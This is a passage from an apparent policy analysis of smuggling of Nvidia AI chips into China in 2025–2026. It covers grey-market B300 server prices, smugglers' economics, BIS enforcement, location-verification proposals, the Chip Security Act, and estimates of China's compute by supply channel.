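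By June the Financial Times had found prices above 8 million yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. On 3 November the Financial Times reported a sale at 18.5 million, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026). Later that month a Washington Post reporter found sellers in Shenzhen asking about 20 million, but did not authenticate the hardware.

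| | Price in China (yuan) | In dollars | US or world price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million | $570,000 | $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | about 7 million | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million | $1.2 million | nearly $400,000 | 3.0 |
| Early November 2026 | 18.5 million | $2.8 million | $600,000 | 4.7 |
| Late November 2026 | about 20 million | $3 million | $600,000 | 5.0 |

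The June ratio is misleading because the Financial Times used a much lower American price than Reuters had two months earlier, perhaps for a server with less equipment. With Reuters' American price of $550,000, the ratio would be 2.1, which fits the modest rise in the Chinese price since April.

It is also somewhat unclear what was sold in November. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, calls the $2.8 million item a "rack", which often means a cabinet of 72 chips, but the $600,000 world price matches an eight-chip server. For the late November quotes, Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, gives a top price of $3.4 million and a markup of five to six times, which also implies a US price of around $600,000.

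Freight and an ordinary dealer's margin could explain most of the 1.1 ratio in late 2025, so one of the strictest US chip bans seems to have cost Chinese buyers very little. But the B300 had been shipping only since September, and a new product's first prices can be unusual. Epoch AI's assumption about grey-market markups also suggests a larger gap, although its baseline is the manufacturer's price, which is lower than an American retailer's.

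Rental prices support the lower figure. The Financial Times found in June that renting AI chips inside China cost at least as much as in the United States. Renting had previously been cheaper in China because smuggled chips were so plentiful.

The later ratios are too high for lost shipments to explain. If seizures were a smuggler's only extra cost, the smuggler would have to lose 45 percent of shipments to merely break even at a ratio of 1.8, and 79 percent at 4.7. No published case suggests seizures close to that scale. Most of the price gap must go to middlemen, to people who are paid for risking prison, and to the few sellers who still have a working route and can charge high prices.

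### The first half of 2026 as a test

The American ban on the B300 did not change between January and June. The January policy on case-by-case licences covered only weaker chips such as the H200. If that policy affected the B300's price, it should have lowered the price by giving buyers the prospect of a legal alternative.

Washington stepped up enforcement at the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro charges on 19 March. Authorities in Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations, which closed some of the routes traders had been using. Reuters' sources said B300 prices had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure.

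The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) attributes the surge to fear among brokers and shipping companies after the arrest of Super Micro's co-founder. That is plausible, since a smuggler who had seen the authorities do little for years would have good reason to reconsider after they arrested a board member of a large server maker. But the article relies on the same four Reuters sources for its prices, and nobody has published a price from just before the arrests, so most of the 3 million yuan increase could have come in January and February or in April.

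January to April is a better test than the full half-year because BIS's guidance of 31 May on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have raised the June price. The guidance didn't change the ban on sending a B300 to China, but it may have led some of those companies to buy on the grey market.

Over the cleaner period, the price rose 75 percent in China, measured in yuan, and 10 percent in the United States. This is good evidence that a ban can become much more expensive to evade without any change to its text. The evidence that the arrests caused the increase is weaker, because demand was also growing very fast in those months.

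### Demand, memory and Beijing

Chinese AI companies needed far more computing power in early 2026 than in late 2025. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that their models processed up to six or seven times as many tokens in February and March as in December, according to Morgan Stanley figures in The Standard. Semafor attributes the price rise to both the rush for chips and the smuggling crackdown.

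Demand alone can't widen the price gap, though. If smugglers could bring in any number of servers at the old cost, extra customers would lead to more smuggling at the same price. A wider gap means the next server has become harder to bring in, either because of enforcement or because existing routes are full. After a sudden jump in demand, routes could stay full for months even if enforcement didn't change.

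Prices of other hardware suggest that the shortage was broader than one crackdown:

| | Late 2025 or early 2026 (yuan) | June 2026 (yuan) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 server | 4 million | over 8 million | about 2 times |
| RTX 6000 Pro workstation card | 50,000 | up to 130,000 | up to 2.6 times |
| A100 server | 200,000 | up to 600,000 | up to 3 times |

If the crackdown on server smuggling were the main cause of the price rises, the B300 should have risen most, but it rose least. Most of the A100 servers on sale had presumably been in China for years, so the Super Micro arrests could not have affected them, and the RTX 6000 Pro is a single card, which is much easier to hide than a server. The crackdown could still have raised the prices of both if companies that could no longer afford a B300 bought the cheaper hardware instead. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers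 are selling for $1.1 million*, the RTX 6000 Pro's 96 gigabytes of memory make it attractive to start-ups. Such switching is probably part of the explanation, but a general surge in demand would produce the same pattern.

Memory is a much smaller factor. A server contains about 2.3 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, with 288 gigabytes in each B300, and memory became more expensive worldwide in 2026. But American buyers pay for the same memory, and the US price rose by only about $100,000 between late 2025 and November, while the Chinese price rose by more than $2.2 million. Even if memory caused all of the American increase, it would explain less than 5 percent of the Chinese one.

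However, the American price may not reflect scarcity. New B300s were taking months to arrive, so American customers paying the list price also had to wait. A dealer in Shenzhen with a server in stock can charge extra for immediate delivery, so some of the price gap would exist without any ban.

Beijing also contributed to higher prices. Its customs officers kept out H200s that Washington had approved, and Reuters' sources said that uncertainty over the H200 had pushed up the price of the B300. But Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, notes that Beijing had banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres a year earlier, which should have reduced demand for smuggled ones.

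China's customs freeze may account for a large part of the November price of a B300 server. The server is worth about 20 H100e, so a buyer paying 18.5 million yuan spends about $140,000 per H100e. A licensed H200 provides one H100e for perhaps $25,000 to $30,000. If Beijing admitted the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, its companies could get the same computing power for about a fifth of the grey-market price, and few would then pay 18.5 million yuan for a smuggled server.

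The freeze doesn't explain the timing of the autumn increase very well. Fadilpasic (2026) reported in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* that Nvidia had resumed shipments to China by September, though only in small quantities and under tight control. Yet the price of a B300 server more than doubled between June and early November.

Nvidia's own checks fit the timing better. According to a Financial Times report that ServerNews summarised, the company drew up a list of customers that had passed its compliance checks, which cut the number of its Asian customers by more than half, and smuggling fell. This was enforcement by the seller, which had failed in the Megaspeed case. The government also deserves some credit, because the arrests gave Nvidia more reason to be careful.

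### How far to trust the November prices

Hardly anyone buys these servers openly, so one desperate customer or ambitious seller can move the reported price. The late November figures are asking prices for machines that nobody authenticated. A seller may ask for 20 million yuan and accept 14 million, or may not have a server at all. Some of the demand comes from outside China. One Shenzhen vendor told the Post that he also sold to Russians and Iranians, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026).

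Rents provide a rough check on purchase prices. In April, renting a B300 server in China cost up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, or a little under $5 per chip per hour. Before electricity costs, an owner charging that rent would recover a purchase price of 7 million yuan in about three years and one of 18.5 million yuan in eight years, by which time the chips would be badly out of date.

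So either Chinese rents had also risen several-fold by November, or 18.5 million yuan was far more than most buyers were paying. Such a rise in rents seems unlikely, because until 19 November Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in Malaysia instead. Those who paid such prices may have been the few who needed to keep the machine in China or expected foreign rentals to end.

The April price is better supported than the November ones. It came from four people in the industry, it was consistent with server rental prices, and the Financial Times found a similar price two months later.

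### Cheap servers abroad, expensive ones in Shenzhen

In late November, when prices in Shenzhen were at their highest, sellers elsewhere were offering unusually large numbers of B300s, including deals for thousands of the chips. Stan reports that three people told CNBC about the surge. One of them, Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, said the new rule on remote access had directly caused it and that one seller had given the rule as its reason for selling.

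These chips were probably not in China, so the glut would not necessarily lower prices there. According to the other two people, the B300s were originally for operators with Chinese tenants, the business that the rule restricts. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the American server price, 5,000 B300s are worth about $375 million, so a few abandoned projects would be enough to produce the offers Duhamel described.

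Prices can fall abroad while rising in Shenzhen if chips can't easily move between the two markets. The rule would lower prices abroad by leaving data centres in Southeast Asia with chips they can't use for Chinese tenants, and raise prices in Shenzhen by giving those tenants more reason to look for chips in China. Nvidia had also reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which would make it harder for smugglers to get new ones.

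The same price gap makes smuggling very profitable. A trader who bought an unwanted server in Malaysia for $600,000 and sold it in Shenzhen for $3 million would make $2.4 million before other costs. If many of the surplus B300s reach China, the price there should fall over the next few months.

The rule can't have caused most of the price rise. The 18.5 million yuan sale was in the news by 3 November, nearly two weeks before BIS announced the rule, and the later increase to 20 million yuan is well within the uncertainty of an asking price.

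### What the price doesn't show about quantity

A higher price is easily mistaken for proof that fewer servers arrived. Take an invented market in which Chinese buyers would take 1,000 smuggled servers a month at 4 million yuan each. The price then rises to 7 million, as it did by April. How many servers they buy at the new price depends on how sensitive they are to price and on whether demand has grown in the meantime:

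| For each 1 percent rise in price, buyers want | Servers a month if demand is unchanged | Servers a month if demand has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent fewer | 760 | 1,510 |
| 1 percent fewer | 570 | 1,140 |
| 2 percent fewer | 330 | 650 |

The same price rise is consistent with either a two-thirds fall in smuggling or a 50 percent increase. In the middle row, demand would have to grow by only 75 percent for smugglers to keep delivering 1,000 servers a month. Growth of that size is easy to believe with some Chinese models processing six or seven times as many tokens as in December, though companies met part of the need with better software and chips they already had.

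At a price of 18.5 million yuan, demand in the middle row would have to be 4.6 times its original level to keep arrivals at 1,000. If the November price is typical, smuggling is therefore more likely to have actually fallen by November than by April. The Financial Times reported such a fall, but ServerNews' summary gives no figure.

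## The enforcement budget and the proposal to track chips

In 2024 BIS had just under $200 million to administer and enforce all its export rules. That would buy about 65 B300 servers at the prices sellers in Shenzhen were asking in 2026. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027. Congress is also close to passing a law that would make companies verify where their AI chips are after they leave the United States.

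### What BIS has to work with

The 2024 budget figure comes from Allen's paper for CSIS, which also cites reporting by The Information on at least eight Chinese chip-smuggling networks. Each had made deals worth more than $100 million, so the deals of any two networks together exceeded BIS's budget for the year. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that $510 million of servers left for China in about three weeks. That is two and a half times the 2024 budget and more than the whole request for 2027.

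Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, doubt that $450 million would fully solve the problem, partly because the agency's technology is outdated, but it would still be a very large increase. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that an additional BIS employee costs $240,000 a year. If BIS spent an extra $250 million entirely on staff, it could pay for about 1,000 more people at that rate.

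Few of the existing staff work abroad. In the early 2020s, BIS had about a dozen export control officers in foreign posts and completed a little over 1,000 end-use checks in a typical year, across all types of controlled goods. American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a site in mainland China, and the government can delay or refuse a visit.

Even if inspectors had free access to China, it would not help much against smuggling. An end-use check starts from a declared address, and the declared address of a smuggled server is usually in Malaysia or Singapore. Inspectors who go there may find that the server is gone, but they won't learn where it went. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

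### The smuggler's sum

Smugglers who care only about money will compare the profit on a server with the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the punishment. A 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine is an expected penalty of $100,000, so it deters those who would make less than that.

The B300 prices make it possible to try this with real numbers. The table takes the gap between the Chinese and American prices as the profit, before freight and middlemen, and the legal maximum of twice the goods' value as the civil fine:

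| | Profit per server | Largest civil fine | Chance of paying it that would cancel the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $70,000 | $1 million | 7% |
| April 2026 | $450,000 | $1.1 million | 41% |
| Late November 2026 | $2.4 million | $1.2 million | More than 100% |

In late 2025, a 7 percent chance of the maximum fine would have made smuggling a B300 unprofitable on average. People smuggled them anyway, so they probably thought the risk was lower than that, didn't expect to pay the fine, or had bought their servers well below the American retail price.

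By late November the fine was only half the profit, if the asking prices were real. BIS could then have caught and fined every smuggler, and the trade would still have been profitable. If a court also took back the profit, the chance of being caught would still have to be very high, at 67 percent, to wipe out the expected gain. This is a side effect of a crackdown, which drives up the price in China and makes smuggling more attractive to anyone still willing to take the risk.

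Prison changes an organiser's calculation because they can't treat it as a business expense. But the sentence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of servers. Suppose an organiser would pay $20 million to avoid a likely prison term. That is equivalent to a penalty of $2 million per server for ten servers, but only $20,000 per server for 1,000. The main deterrent to large schemes is therefore that they are easier to find.

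More money for BIS would raise the chance of being caught and could shorten the wait for a penalty, which was about four years for Applied Materials. Epoch AI guesses that investigators have found a quarter of all smuggled compute, but detection doesn't always lead to punishment. Ruei-Tsang Chang, one of the three men first charged in the Super Micro case, is still a fugitive.

In theory, doubling the fine deters smugglers as much as doubling the chance of catching them, but a higher maximum fine adds deterrence only if smugglers can pay more. A shell company with $50,000 in the bank loses the same $50,000 whether the fine is $1 million or $10 million.

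Rewards for informants would raise violators' chance of being caught without requiring many more agents. The US securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in successful cases. At those rates, an informant would receive between $100 million and $300 million from the maximum fine on $510 million of servers, if the government could collect the fine. Rewards would be most effective against schemes that need many helpers, such as those that involve building and labeling fake servers.

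### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification could raise the chance of catching violators for far less than the cost of inspecting every data centre. Each advanced AI chip already contains a unique cryptographic key. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. The server then checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and the time taken. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

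The delay limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and equipment along the way adds delay.

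Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a message from a Singapore server to a chip in Shenzhen and the chip's own reply take at least 26 milliseconds in total. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 kilometres, so it could be in Shenzhen or in Malaysia on a bad connection.

The location of the servers also matters. A circle of 1,000 kilometres around Bangkok includes a corner of China's Yunnan province, so a server in Bangkok could rule out China only if the chip answered within about 7 milliseconds.

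IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favors this method over GPS because it is harder to falsify, although it is much less precise. Telling whether a chip is in Malaysia or China doesn't require much precision. Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version has already worked on H100s. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The highest figure is about the price of 21 B300 servers in the United States.

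### What it would miss

A chip can respond only once someone has installed it, switched it on and connected it to a network, so it cannot be tracked this way between the factory and the data centre. For that stage, US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments that they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

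People could also try to interfere with the network, the landmark servers or the chip's key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many servers near high-risk countries and keeping a central register of where each chip should be. They accept that any method can be evaded, but think a method is worth having if it makes evasion expensive enough.

The register also matters because a smuggler's easiest way to evade tracking is to let the chip stop responding, which is suspicious only if somebody knows that the chip should respond. In the Super Micro case, the servers had left within weeks of one another and may never have been switched on in Southeast Asia. A register could have flagged them as missing once their installation date had passed, possibly before the company's auditors visited the warehouse but probably too late to stop the shipments.

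Tracking would have been much more useful against the replicas, because a dummy server with a copied serial number may fool an inspector but has no key to sign a response.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that knowing where a chip is means little without knowing who is using it. A processor in Singapore could be serving an American company or a front for a Chinese one. This is a good objection to relying on tracking to control remote access, where the chips are in permitted locations. It is much weaker against using tracking to detect smuggling, because a chip that has no licence to be in Shenzhen shouldn't be there, whoever is using it.

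### Other checks that BIS could start within a year

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that they think BIS, exporters or independent auditors could start using in about a year. They rate delay-based checks, on-site inspections and random return requests as highly effective, and checks of shipping documents as weak.

In a random return request, BIS would name a specific chip and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to an American embassy or trade office. If the chip were in another country, the owner would find it difficult or impossible to produce it in time. The burden would be modest, because data centres already replace broken chips. In one American fleet of 1,056 A100s and H100s, about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year.

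A few random requests are enough to find a large gap. Nvidia could not locate 37 percent of the processors Megaspeed had imported. If those chips were really gone, five random requests would have missed all of them about 10 percent of the time, and ten requests about 1 percent of the time. A request could also fail because a chip was lost or faulty, which the owner would have to explain, so one failure shouldn't be treated as proof.

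Inspections give better evidence but take more work, and people can deceive the inspectors. According to the Super Micro indictment, one defendant pretended to be an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check people's credentials in advance and test that the machines work.

Comparing an order with the buyer's business would cost little, though they rate this check as weak by itself. It would still catch some blatant cases, such as a drug maker buying far more AI chips than it would seem to need. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

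*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious about tracking. It also recommends delay-based checks followed by physical inspections, but it calls the cost "non-trivial" and says supporters of tracking have paid too little attention to its weaknesses. It considers mail-in inspections less robust than delay-based checks, while Avellar and Grunewald give both methods their top rating for effectiveness.

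According to both papers, tracking mostly produces leads. Following them up could be a lot of work. If 1 million tracked chips were abroad in 125,000 servers, and 1 percent of the servers stopped responding each month because of repairs, moves and network faults, BIS would get 1,250 alerts a month. That is about as many as the end-use checks it does in a typical year. It could investigate only the most suspicious alerts, such as those from a whole building where the servers all stopped responding at once.

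### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a system of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as optional software for managing chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

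On 30 November 2026, the day before House members questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as Megaspeed, that mainly rent out AI chips. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

A small program on the customer's servers reports which chips are there and whether they are working properly, and Nvidia combines this with communication delays to estimate where the chips are. The program covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small share of the chips Nvidia has sold, and roughly as many as Megaspeed alone is known to have imported.

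If Megaspeed had run the software in 2025, Nvidia could have compared its sales records with a list of working chips without asking to look inside boxes. Any chips missing from that list would at least have prompted questions sooner. But Nvidia has less power over a company that buys through others, as Megaspeed did through Aivres, and a smuggler selling to an unnamed buyer in Shenzhen has no reason to install the software.

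Huang told the Senate that the tool helps to "detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that no company can stop smuggling alone. He is right about the second point, partly because Nvidia earns money from the customers it would have to report. CSET therefore wants an independent, BIS-certified organisation to run the landmark servers, and a single body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after it changes hands.

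### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would replace Nvidia's voluntary policy with a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. Within a year after the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on advanced chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone had diverted the chip, as far as practicable.

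The committee's version doesn't require location signals. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the Commerce Department could choose on-site audits or legal attestations instead. That choice would greatly affect how well the law works, because an attestation is another written promise, much like those in the January 2026 rule on H200s, and a dishonest buyer would sign it.

Inspections could also miss violations. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, so an owner might anticipate a visit and move the evidence beforehand. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring that audits come at short notice.

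On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House's final version includes the Chip Security Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). It also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort in 2025 to remove a similar measure, but the Huang hearings strengthened support for this package in both parties.

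The bill is not yet law. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported on 8 December, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the House could vote on it as soon as that week.

### Objections to compulsory tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that they could meet the requirements. They never put that in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. But Nvidia now requires some customers to run a tool that estimates chip locations, so the claim that tracking is infeasible has become hard to defend. Tracking is still largely untested against people trying to defeat it.

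Cost is a weaker objection. The Congressional Budget Office expects the law to require ten more BIS employees and $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate excludes what companies would spend on the mechanisms, because they already need a licence to export the chips and have no right to one. Avellar and Grunewald's estimates suggest that delay-based checks would cost little for a company of Nvidia's size. Inspecting thousands of sites would cost much more.

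Security is a more serious concern. Any new function that communicates with the outside world could contain a flaw, and that flaw could be repeated in millions of chips. A system that could switch chips off remotely would be especially dangerous if an attacker gained control of it. But a location check only needs to sign a number and send it back. Avellar and Grunewald describe a design that keeps the signing key in secure hardware and limits its contact with the rest of the chip. A cautious customer might still object, since outsiders can't easily confirm that the firmware does nothing else.

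Chinese officials were suspicious of chip tracking before any tracking law existed. In July 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the chip and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A year later, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

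How much this matters depends on what the controls are for. ITIF wants to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, and a chip that reports its location to Americans is harder to sell to them. McGuire, who opposes the H200 sales anyway, would lose little if Chinese buyers refused such a chip. Customers in other countries may matter more. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. Data centre operators in Brazil or the Gulf might reasonably worry that a tracking system could later become a remote off switch.

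### A rule written for enforcers

The Chip Security Act is meant to improve enforcement, but it would also create a new export rule. An American company can now sell H100s to an approved British data centre without any way to check on them later. Once the Act's requirement took effect, the same sale would be unlawful unless the chips had a security mechanism. The Congressional Budget Office expects the law to lead BIS to deny more licences.

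Tracking could also lead to looser rules. According to an earlier version of the bill, published by the House Select Committee on China, tracking would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partner countries. If BIS could see that chips in Malaysia were staying there, it would have less reason to keep requiring a licence for every shipment, which it has done since November. A cap like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule would also be harder to justify.

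Those who want stricter rules and those who want better enforcement can therefore support the same bill, but neither group would get quick results. The bill sets a deadline of one year after enactment, so companies could export chips without a tracking mechanism until about the end of 2027. The law would also do little about smuggled chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install an update that reports the chips' location.

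## How much each channel supplies, and how the dispute could be tested

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use AI compute equivalent to roughly 3 million H100 chips. They rented about a third of it abroad, and smugglers had supplied about a fifth. Whether stricter rules or better enforcement would have reduced the total more depends mainly on whether the rentals count and on how much was smuggled, an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of five.

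### The four channels

In the spring of 2026, ChinaTalk estimated the total from all four channels at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The table uses ChinaTalk's figures except for smuggling, where it uses Epoch AI's newer, higher estimate.

| Channel | H100e | 90% interval | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | H200s sold since; the H20's fast memory |
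| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | The smallest makers; the cost of weaker software |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Everything smuggled in 2026 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Unreported contracts, apart from a rough allowance |

Legal imports are the best-documented channel because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. H20s make up nearly half of the compute. The decision to allow H200 sales has added little so far, since only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

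Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in the domestic figure, and most of that share may depend on TSMC dies that it obtained illegally. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei's processors comprise 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which would have needed 1.9 million dies. TSMC unknowingly made about that many for Huawei.

Domestic output is growing quickly, though. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million processors in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e, which would nearly double the domestic stock in a year. Half would be a model that uses slower, more easily available memory, so the shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei less than it did. Nvidia should produce about 23 million H100e that year.

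Some of the evidence since Epoch AI's April estimate suggests less smuggling, and some suggests more. Nvidia, which at first could not find 50,000 of Megaspeed's processors, later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. If so, one of the two largest cases on Epoch AI's list shrinks to almost nothing. But Grunewald also cites a report by The Information that Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is half of Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025, though it is unclear how many of them belong to the known cases.

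Trade statistics can reveal possible smuggling even when no one is caught. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the $31,000 a chip implied by the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 100,000 chips through Malaysia alone. Some of the gap may have a legitimate explanation. Chinese customs records where goods were made, so a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could produce the same mismatch. The category also includes ordinary servers without AI chips.

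In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) argue that the servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia, at an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, cost far too much to be ordinary machines. They find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, and say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. The Super Micro servers, which Epoch AI rates at 141,000 H100e, would need a little over 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts could correspond to as much as 2 million H100e, more than the top of Epoch AI's range. The 1.5-gigawatt figure presumably includes 2026, but it still suggests that Epoch AI's median is more likely to be too low than too high.

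Rented compute is the hardest of the four channels to count. The Carnegie Endowment finds solid evidence that Chinese companies rent compute in third countries, but much less evidence about rentals inside the United States. It suspects that they avoid American data centres because the US government can more easily monitor their activity there.

### A weak cross-check

A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from demand, starting with how much compute China's AI services need. It calculated that chatbots, business software, surveillance and other uses keep 237,000 H100e running continuously. Allowing for idle time raised that to 431,000, and training added 128,000. The article then assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, so it divided the sum by 0.2 to reach 2.8 million, almost exactly the first article's total.

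The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The calculation seems to allow for idle time twice, once for the chips serving users and again for the whole stock. Training uses about 34,000 H100e averaged over the year, which brings the total in use at any moment to around 271,000. If 20 percent of the stock is in use, the stock is only 1.4 million. The 20 percent figure came largely from conversations, and at 10 percent the corrected estimate would be 2.7 million.

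As another check, a reader's comment on the first article cites a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100e, which is reasonably close to the table's total of 2 million for the three channels inside China.

### Counting chips or counting speed

CSIS projected that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025: 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and B20s, and 1.9 million Huawei processors. The projection left out smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. Epoch AI's figures imply only about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from the same legal and domestic sources.

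Most of the difference comes from the unit. An H20 counts as one accelerator but only 0.15 H100e. If each group in the CSIS count has the mix of models that ChinaTalk found, the 4.6 million accelerators equal about 1.9 million H100e. The rest of the gap comes from CSIS's larger chip counts. CSIS counts more than three times as many A800s and H800s as ChinaTalk, and it forecast H20 deliveries that Washington blocked in April 2025.

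How far behind China appears to be depends greatly on the unit used. The United States has three times as many accelerators as China by the CSIS count. Measured by computing power, five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's stock and Chinese companies just over 5 percent, a ratio of about 14 to 1 before counting smuggled and rented chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share at about 10 percent based on customs records, which may include some of the smuggled chips.

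The choice of unit also affects which channel looks larger. Legal imports total almost 2 million chips, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is 466,000, so counting chips makes the gaps in the rules look four times as important as smuggling. Measured in H100e, smuggling is larger, at 660,000 against 460,000 for legal imports, because smugglers carry the best chips and Nvidia deliberately slowed down the legal ones. That order holds for training, but H20s should count for much more when comparing capacity to run models.

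### Three counterfactuals

Estimating what the controls have achieved requires guessing what China would have bought without them. Epoch AI puts the world total at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Subtracting Google's own chips (almost 4 million H100e), Amazon's and Huawei's leaves perhaps 15 million that Chinese companies could have bought. If China had kept a 20 percent share of that market, roughly its share of Nvidia's AI chip sales before the controls, it would have bought 3 million H100e. Mills reports that China's share of Nvidia's total sales had fallen to 9 percent by fiscal 2026.

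Assume also that the factories could not have made more chips, and that Chinese companies rented abroad only because they could not buy. Of the 3 million, the rules allowed sales of 460,000 and forbade 2.54 million. Smugglers delivered 660,000 of the forbidden part, so leakage was 26 percent. The table leaves out domestic chips and compares three alternatives with what happened:

| Foreign compute, in millions of H100e | Bought legally | Smuggled | Rented | Total |
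|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0.46 | 0.66 | 1.03 | 2.15 |
| Same rules, perfect enforcement | 0.46 | 0 | 1.03 | 1.49 |
| Ban on all purchases and rentals, 26 percent leakage | 0 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 1.05 |
| No rules | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Compared with having no rules, the export rules kept 1.88 million H100e out of China even with the enforcement that existed, almost three times what smugglers brought in. This favours the rules as the larger limit, but enforcement contributed too, since Nvidia and the server makers obeyed partly because they feared penalties. Chinese companies then recovered more than half of the lost compute by renting it, so the net reduction was only 850,000 H100e.

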